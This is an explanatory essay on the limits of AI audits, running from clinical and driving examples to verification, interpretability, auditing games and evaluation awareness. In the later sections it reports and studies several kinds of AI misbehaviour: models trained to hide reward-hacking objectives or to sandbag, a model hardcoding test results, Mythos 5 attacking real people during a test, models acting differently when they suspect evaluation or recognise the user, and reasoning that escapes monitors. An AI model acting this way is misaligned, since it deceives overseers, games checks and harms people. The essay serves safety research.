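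The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes partly from differences between patients and partly from differences in method. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored any alert that came after a doctor had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two groups had defined sepsis differently. Epic made the same point in its defence. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic also criticised the researchers for not calibrating the model to their own patients. These objections help to explain the gap, but Epic's figures were still a poor guide for a hospital that wanted to find the cases its doctors were missing.

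Performance also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the model's AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a set of decision trees, let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients, and adopted an international definition of sepsis. The Michigan study was probably not the only reason for the change. Epic began work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the study came out, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review.

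Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 visits to four hospital systems. It beat the original at all four, and its AUROCs roughly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the results still varied:

| Hospital system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged visits with sepsis |
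|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

Michigan misses 40% of sepsis cases with a cut-off of 14, and would miss more if it copied Emory's cut-off of 37. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than at Oregon or Emory, because so few of its patients had sepsis. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon and the model separated patients equally well, about half of its alerts would be right instead of a fifth.

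The model performed worst at the two hospital systems that each consisted of a single specialist centre with more complicated patients. All four systems had tuned the model before using it, so the results don't show how it would perform without tuning. Wong and colleagues conclude that every hospital should test the model on its own patients, which implies that no central audit can replace local ones.

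### Waymo's average and its freeways

An excellent overall record can also hide failures in one uncommon situation. In September 2026 Waymo reported that over 271 million miles its driverless cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reported that an independent study of about 50 million miles counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for the cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

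On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, where workers may be on the road. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) also mentions a video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the repeated incursions into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its operating areas.

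The ban is consistent with the safety record. Waymo's figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a construction closure once in 100,000 miles, enters it by mistake one time in ten, and injures someone in 1% of those mistakes. In 271 million miles, the cars would meet about 2,700 closures, enter about 270 by mistake, and injure someone about three times. Those three injuries would lower the reduction from 82% to 81.7%. The other mistakes wouldn't affect the figure, because it counts only crashes that injure someone.

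An auditor could therefore endorse the 82% figure and still know very little about how the cars perform in closed freeway lanes. The auditor would have to measure that separately, as with the bank's rare cases. But identifying the condition did not solve the problem. The incursions continued even though the department had already restricted the cars after similar incidents on 18 May and Waymo had made corrections.

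### Monitoring after release

A common reply to these examples is that auditors don't need to foresee every condition, because someone can monitor the system in use and step in when it gets worse. The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues shows that labelled data from the new setting is necessary, and monitoring is the only way to get it. How well monitoring works depends on whether the outcomes appear and how soon.

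Changes in the inputs are the quickest to detect. The bank could notice within days that the share of applicants paid from abroad had risen from 10% to 17%, which is enough to push the audited model's error rate above 5%. It could also train a classifier to tell this month's applications from those in the audit. But some of the changes a classifier detects are harmless, and it can't detect a recession that changes who repays without changing the applications.

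Errors can take years to show up. If a bank uses a model to approve loans and counts a loan as bad when the borrower defaults within two years, it needs two years to learn the full error rate for this month's loans, and it keeps lending in the meantime. Refused applicants leave no repayment records, so the model could start wrongly refusing everyone in a district without the bank's repayment data looking any worse.

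In medicine, a model can appear less accurate because doctors act on its correct predictions. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, studied models whose alerts prompt doctors to prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will fall ill without treatment, and that a model flags 120 patients, including 80 of those 100. It catches 80% of the cases, and 67% of its alerts are right. If doctors treat everyone it flags and the treatment prevents half of the illnesses, only 40 of the flagged patients fall ill, along with the 20 whom the model missed. In the records, the model then appears to have caught 40 of 60 cases, or 67%, and only 33% of its alerts appear to have been right. A hospital could mistake this drop for distribution shift and abandon a model that was helping to prevent 40 illnesses.

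Monitoring can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and tested body fluids for infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient may count as a sepsis case partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues consider this a possible bias in their study. It was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the hospitals switched models, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

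The most reliable remedy is to withhold the alerts for a few randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to justify ethically once doctors depend on the alerts. A bank could similarly lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse, and accept the losses. Monitoring only patients' overall health avoids the ethical problem, but it can't distinguish a bad model from an ineffective treatment or from doctors who ignore the alerts.

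Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many illnesses the alerts prevented and adding them back. In the example, adding the 40 prevented cases to the 60 observed ones restores the total of 100. The model missed 20 of these, so it caught 80%. The correction worked well in their simulations. But in a real hospital, someone must first estimate how well the treatment works, and that estimate is wrong if the treated and untreated patients differ in a way nobody recorded.

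Many developers and hospitals do not systematically monitor their AI tools. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after release. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, says that nobody systematically re-evaluates most clinical AI tools in use, although changes in laboratory equipment, patients or record-keeping can make them perform worse.

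Even when monitoring finds a problem, the correction may come late. The Michigan researchers published their results three years after Epic released its first sepsis model, and Epic had a replacement ready the following year. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

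## Does access to the weights let an auditor predict behaviour?

An auditor who has tested a system on one hospital's patients, or in one year's economic conditions, has to guess how it will behave under other conditions. The weights seem to offer a way to avoid guessing, because they determine what the model does even with inputs nobody has thought to test. Researchers have tried to derive statements about behaviour from the weights by mathematical proof, and by searching the network's internal activity for patterns that people can understand.

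### Proving a claim for every input

Formal verification means proving that a program has some property for every input in a given range. With neural networks, researchers most often try to prove that small changes to an input can't change the answer. If an input x consists of the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, the claim is

answer(x′) = answer(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Suppose x is a colour picture of a stop sign, 32 by 32 pixels, which a computer stores as 3,072 brightness values. If ε allows each value to go up one step, down one step or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² versions of the picture, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. A proof covers all of them, whereas passing ten thousand tests would leave almost all of them untried.

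The simplest way to attempt a proof is to work out the range of values that each unit of the network can produce. Many networks use units that apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with only two such units:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the auditor wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and the sum can't be more than 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is 1, because the first term is positive only when x₁ is larger and the second only when x₂ is larger. The range calculation gives 2 because it assumes the two terms can vary independently.

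To close the gap, the auditor can split the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second term is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first term is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1, so the claim is proved. But every ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n of them may require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation, not the undecidability established by Rice's theorem. Anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample by running it through the network, but nobody knows a method that can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network.

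Many real problems are much easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary, and found that it could ignore many ReLUs. They tried it on 45 networks from a prototype system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier specialised tools had handled 10 to 20 units. They proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. The proofs covered whole regions of possible flight situations, so they did not depend on which situations a tester chose.

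### The state of verification in 2026

Researchers compare their verification programs in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the claim in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Like most of the leading programs, it tracks how each unit depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds than plain ranges, and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose. It solved all 186 problems about the collision-avoidance networks, many of them in about two seconds. A program that its creators wrote in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code came second, solving 3,108 problems.

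The networks ranged from 275 weights to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest was an image classifier, and the winner proved all 18 claims about it. On traffic-sign networks with fewer than two million weights, it proved none of the 45 claims, found counterexamples to 36 and could not settle the other nine. An auditor would value the counterexamples too, since each is a slightly altered picture that the network gets wrong.

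A few of the competition's results also show why an auditor should treat reported proofs with caution. One set of 200 problems concerned small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The overall winner settled 123 of them, but the program that came tenth overall reported proofs of all 200. Under the rules, a reported proof counts unless another program finds a valid counterexample, and the people who set these problems had already removed most of those with easily found counterexamples. The full score therefore doesn't establish that all 200 proofs were sound. Another program gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers in the main track. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs in a written form that a separate program could check.

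Verification could already be useful for a lending model with a few dozen meaningful inputs. The 2026 competition introduced a format for claims that compare several runs of the same network. Such a claim could be that two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex always get the same decision, or that earning more never lowers anyone's score. A proof would cover every applicant in the range, while paired tests can only check a sample. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 claims about a group of networks for databases and video streaming, including some claims that a larger input always produces a larger output.

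A proof of this kind would also hold until the software company retrains the model, even if a recession changes the mix of applicants, because it covers rare applicants as well as common ones. But the bank couldn't use it to predict how many borrowers will default, because that depends on the borrowers as well as on the network.

### Claims that nobody can write as a formula

Verification of language models is at a much earlier stage. The transformers in the competition had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly, because their designers had kept them small enough to verify. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and they examined what happens when those numbers change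 slightly. In their main tests, the largest changes were 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A guarantee for changes that small doesn't cover replacing a single word in the prompt.

For results that span several layers, Zhang and colleagues estimated part of the possible error from samples and then added a safety margin, so these guarantees are not proofs in the usual sense. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, the method took about 45 minutes per input.

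Even if faster computers and better algorithms solve the problem of size, an auditor will still have to specify the claim to be proved. Every problem in the competition states its claim as inequalities between numbers, such as "the score for 'stop sign' is higher than every other score". An auditor of a chatbot may want to prove that it does not mislead users, but there is no agreed formula for that. A formula would have to specify what is true, what the user already believes and what they will conclude from the answer. Banning false statements would not be enough, since true statements can also mislead.

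One way round this is to use a second network to evaluate the output. In one example from the competition, a network generates pictures of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance. It is hard to write a formula for whether a picture shows a vehicle 20 metres away, so a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier then proves that the estimate is close to the requested distance. If the estimate is wrong, the proof is still valid, but the vehicle is at the wrong distance. A proof that a classifier never labels a chatbot's answers as misleading would have the same weakness.

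### Reading a network's activity

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers inside a network stand for. They use several methods, mainly on the model's activations.

A **probe** is a small classifier that someone trains on activations to detect one particular thing. In its simplest form it computes

score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + b

where the a's are activations and the v's and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. Goyal, Cen and Ho's lie detectors, which did much worse on unfamiliar lies, were probes. An auditor who wants to use a probe must know what to look for and have examples of it. Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. For instance, an auditor might be able to read an applicant's postcode from a lending model's activations although it has no effect on the decision.

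A **sparse autoencoder** doesn't require the auditor to choose a target in advance. Individual units rarely correspond to single concepts, so researchers train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of patterns from a very large collection:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers, or a language model they use, then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature, for example as "government regulation". An auditor can read the list of active features and look for unexpected ones, but the labels are guesses and the reconstruction is never exact.

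An **attribution graph** shows how features affect one another while a model answers a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for the model from 30 million features, added correction terms wherever the stand-in's activations differed from the original's, and traced which features influenced the answer. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To check this, they replaced the Texas features in the real model with California ones, and it answered "Sacramento".

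That experiment is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step. But Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Nobody can interpret the correction terms.

An attribution graph explains the model's answer to a single prompt. It may not let an auditor predict the next answer, because the model may handle even a similar prompt differently. Zhang and colleagues tested two components of GPT-2 that earlier researchers had identified as doing the same job, detecting repeated names. In 60 sentences with a repeated name, one component focused on the expected word every time and was guaranteed to keep doing so under tiny changes to the input. The other focused on the expected word in 36 sentences, and the guarantee held for only one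 of those. An auditor who had looked at only a few of those 36 could have wrongly treated the components as equivalent.

### Games with a planted secret

Researchers usually can't tell whether an interpretability tool's findings about a model are correct, because they don't know the right answer themselves. In an auditing game, one group therefore trains a model to have a hidden property, and others try to discover it.

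Samuel Marks and colleagues reported the best-known game in 2025. It concerned reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, meaning that they score some kinds of answer too highly. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people who did not know this then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective.

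Other researchers later rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3, whose weights are public. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its training as a mixture of invented documents, demonstrations of the behaviour and further training to stop the model from disclosing its aim. The model has 52 habits that serve that aim, so investigators had many chances to notice something odd. A model with a single rare habit could be much harder to catch.

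Marks and colleagues also used two methods that require no access to the weights. In one, the investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, they remove the chat format and let the model continue plain text. Both methods may expose things the model learned to hide only when answering as an assistant. The investigator needs control over the raw text that enters the model, which ordinary chat products don't allow.

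Investigators did worse in another game. The UK's AI Security Institute studied "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. One group trained models to sandbag, and another tried to identify them. Shenoy and colleagues report that the second group tried ten methods, including probes and further training, and that none worked reliably. Access to the weights alone was therefore not enough to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

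Each of these games used only a few models. People also can't replay a game once they know the answer, so it is hard to tell which tools made the difference.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues dealt with both problems by building 56 models and using an AI investigator, which starts every game afresh. All are versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

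They planted each behaviour in some models by training them on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to disclose the behaviour, using either a milder method or a stricter one that directly penalised disclosure. These combinations produced four versions of each of the 14 behaviours.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every run, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

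With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the weights. This tool automated the plain-text method by having another language model write many varied openings and return all the continuations. The next two best tools, with 53.2% and 51.6%, also generated large numbers of prompts automatically.

The investigator also tried five white-box tools. The table shows how much they changed its success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

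| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Stricter | 3.8 points worse |

White-box tools therefore helped most with the models that were already easiest to audit. For models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points. An auditor can't know which of these rows a new commercial model resembles, and it may resemble none of the four.

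The white-box tools sometimes supplied a valuable lead. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of the model, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder showed active features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy and find the behaviour in 8 runs. However, two of the automated prompting tools led to success in 15 runs.

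### Why good evidence goes to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools produced accurate evidence when tested on their own but did little to help the investigator, a problem they call the "tool-to-agent gap". One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for that kind of cheating.

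Other tools were misleading. One was steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. When the investigator used steering to make the models more honest, they often reported faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

Part of the gap may be due to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. A more capable one might make better use of the clues, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as investigators improve. But they also think their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because they planted each behaviour through narrow training, which can leave clear traces in the activations. A harmful tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such traces.

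### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help to predict behaviour that models acquired by themselves. They started by looking for odd responses to real users' prompts. For example, one prompt contained a short program in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model Gemma-3-27B got this range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, typically giving it as 2 to 9. It was misled by the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

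They turned many such experiments into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8, a capable language model, read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the chance that the change would alter the behaviour substantially. It did this with the conversation alone, and then with one of three tools for reading activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two were language models trained to describe activations in words.

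None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and when another Claude model adjusted each tool's prompts and settings overnight. The predictor did use the tools' output, which sometimes corrected its answer but misled it about as often.

The likely reason is that the tools report what is present in the activations but seldom what causes what. In the randomNum case, a description might mention both the variable names and the range without saying that one led to the other. Karvonen and colleagues checked one tool's descriptions and found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

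The predictor was deliberately barred from altering the prompt or the activations, since it could then have found the answer by experiment. The test is therefore a fair measure of reading activations, but not of everything an auditor can do with the weights, such as the kind of intervention that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". An auditor with only black-box access, but without this restriction, could have beaten every tool by changing the prompt and looking at the result. A full investigation of one behaviour this way cost one or two dollars.

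*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, lists making interpretability tools clearly useful to AI investigators as an open problem. This applies to current tools, and both the tools and the investigators are changing quickly.

### Training the model to reveal its secrets

The more promising recent methods use the weights to change the model instead of only reading its activity. Shenoy and colleagues made several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 and gave each a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra weights, to make any copy describe its own behaviour when asked. They also attached the add-on to models they had not used to train it, including the 56 in AuditBench.

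With this tool, the AI investigator succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues compared this with 53% for the next-best method, but the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best black-box tool, so it is unclear whether the add-on performs better. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. For the two sandbagging models on which the earlier methods had failed, 33.0% of its answers reported some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for models with other hidden behaviours. An auditor who relied on a single answer would therefore raise many false alarms.

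With the add-on, the rebuilt model from the Marks game revealed 16 of the 52 habits, compared with two without it. But it never revealed the aim behind them, which was to get high scores from reward models. An auditor would need to know that aim to predict how the model would behave in a new situation. The add-on also worked less well for behaviour that was already present in the model from which the copies were made. In two such cases, correct descriptions fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10%. Anyone auditing a new model from a leading company may face this problem, because there may be no earlier, trustworthy version to start from.

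An auditor can also retrain only a small number of a model's weights on a fixed set of examples and check whether hidden behaviour emerges. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that this worked in controlled settings even when the auditor did not know what would trigger the behaviour. The paper does not compare the method with other auditing methods.

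Audits have a better record when the model is not hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. One person working with an AI investigator identified three models that had been trained to sabotage the company, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the result is encouraging about detecting open misbehaviour but provides little evidence about whether audits would catch a model that hides it well.

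*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no efficient method can detect, even with the full weights. This result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions.

For most models, the weights help an auditor search harder for failures and provide leads to follow, but they don't yet provide a general way to predict behaviour. A lead can still save a lot of work. An auditor who can't test a lending model on all 1,024 combinations of ten attributes might find a feature that responds to foreign qualifications, and start with paired applications that differ only in where the applicant studied. A gap in the results would be a finding that anyone can check without the weights, but if there is no gap, the other combinations still need testing.

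## Is the system that was audited the one people use?

An auditor usually studies a system for a few days or weeks, under conditions agreed with its developer, and writes a report that people rely on for much longer. The report can mislead them even if they use the system in the ways the auditor tested. The model may behave differently when it detects a test, or the developer may give customers a different system from the one it gave the auditor.

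### Recognising a test

A model has "evaluation awareness" if it recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a language model can detect tests without purpose-written code, because its training text includes a great deal about AI tests and many test scenarios contain telltale details such as invented companies.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and calculated

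test score = (answers that point to a test) / (questions asked)

The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did better than its predecessors. The exact figures depend partly on which real conversations the researchers use. In one comparison, every judging model, regardless of who made it, rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use.

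Those models judged finished transcripts because researchers asked them to. A model may also raise the possibility of a test unprompted, while doing a task. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same work, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

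A model that says it might be in a test has not concluded that it is in one. But auditors who count such remarks may miss awareness that the model never puts into words. Models can now do a lot of thinking without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

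An auditor with white-box access can check a model's activations for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. A successful probe does not establish that the model uses the distinction.

Developers can also compare tests with real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions being tested in safety tests and in ordinary use. If the rate is much higher in the tests, the tests probably look artificial. Beam's rates were similar, except in tests that tried to talk it out of its safeguards. The report acknowledges that if a model doesn't mention being tested, that isn't evidence that it is unaware of the test.

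### Does awareness change behaviour?

A high rate of awareness does not by itself make an audit wrong. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 1% of its replies when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the auditor's conversations, the auditor measures

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

If it suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, the rate in use is

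0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

The audit has understated the problem sevenfold. But if the chatbot flatters people equally often in both situations, the audit is accurate no matter how often the chatbot detects signs of a test.

The auditor could try to measure the second rate by counting only the conversations in which the model showed no suspicion, but a thousand tests would produce only about 40. Those conversations may also be unusual in other ways, and the model may have been suspicious in some of them without writing so.

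*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's detection of a test and its change in behaviour because of it varied partly independently, so an auditor has to measure both. Published figures often cover only detection. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a second model scored each transcript for awareness. In 43% of the transcripts, the score meant that signs of awareness inside Mythos 5.2 were connected to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

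That is much lower than the institute's 96%, but the figures come from different tests. The 96% covers all cases in which the model considered the possibility, while the 43% covers only those linked to something it did. Neither figure gives the direction or size of the effect. Readers of Anthropic's report therefore cannot tell whether its safety results are too favourable, and cheema asks the company to measure the effect and publish the result.

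Researchers can measure the effect by keeping the task the same and changing what the model believes about it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. They first compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests made the models look less safe than they were.

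Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions, and the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. For example, an agent might assume that a test measures its persistence, and so push past a warning it was supposed to heed. A developer who complains that an audit made its product look worse than it is may therefore be right.

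An auditor should not excuse bad behaviour just because the model thought the situation was artificial. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

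Some evaluators have decided that they cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

### Who the model thinks is asking

A model may also behave differently depending on who is using it. This matters for audits because some auditors are well known in the field and assistants often receive their users' names. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model reads.

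In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce published an experiment on this question, *User awareness in frontier models*. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with the user. The model had to predict how it would act in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade another answer, or respond to a request that might be harmful.

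The average differences were small. With well-known AI people, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary Americans that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a problem. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale and stopped to reason more often. With the invented employees, the changes were in the same direction but smaller.

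In the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes the model's answers to employees of AI companies as more cautious. That description is fair if "cautious" means less confident, but the model did not refuse well-known people in AI more often on average.

For a few people, the effects were large enough to skew an audit. The model was 7.3 points less likely than average to treat borderline requests as suspicious if they came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more likely if they came from Emily Bender. An auditor who tested the model under either name would get a misleading estimate of how it treats the public.

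Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But the names with the strongest effects differ between models. When the researchers tried all 280 identities on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th.

The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to these effects. In the main experiment, the Claude models mentioned recognising the user in 0.84% of trials and mentioned a test in 1.5%. In conversations with Askell, the older Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30% of its reasoning texts. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%, although their behaviour still changed.

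An auditor can check for this with a paired test, asking the same questions under several names. A test that uses only invented names can't show how the model treats people it recognises.

### Sampling real conversations

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should not rely on test environments alone, but also "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

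Chiodo's proposal deals directly with evaluation awareness because the auditor samples real conversations, in which the model is responding to actual users. The auditor can also use the sample to estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. But the model must already be in use, so any misbehaviour the auditor finds has already reached users. A random sample will also probably miss rare failures and new kinds of attack. Steinhardt's objection is therefore strongest for dangerous capabilities and new models, and weakest for common faults in a product that people already use.

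OpenAI's simulated deployments, in which a new model continues real users' conversations with an older one, are a compromise. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways, including how well it distinguished tests from real use and how often it reasoned that it was in an alignment test. In the simulations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than in traditional tests.

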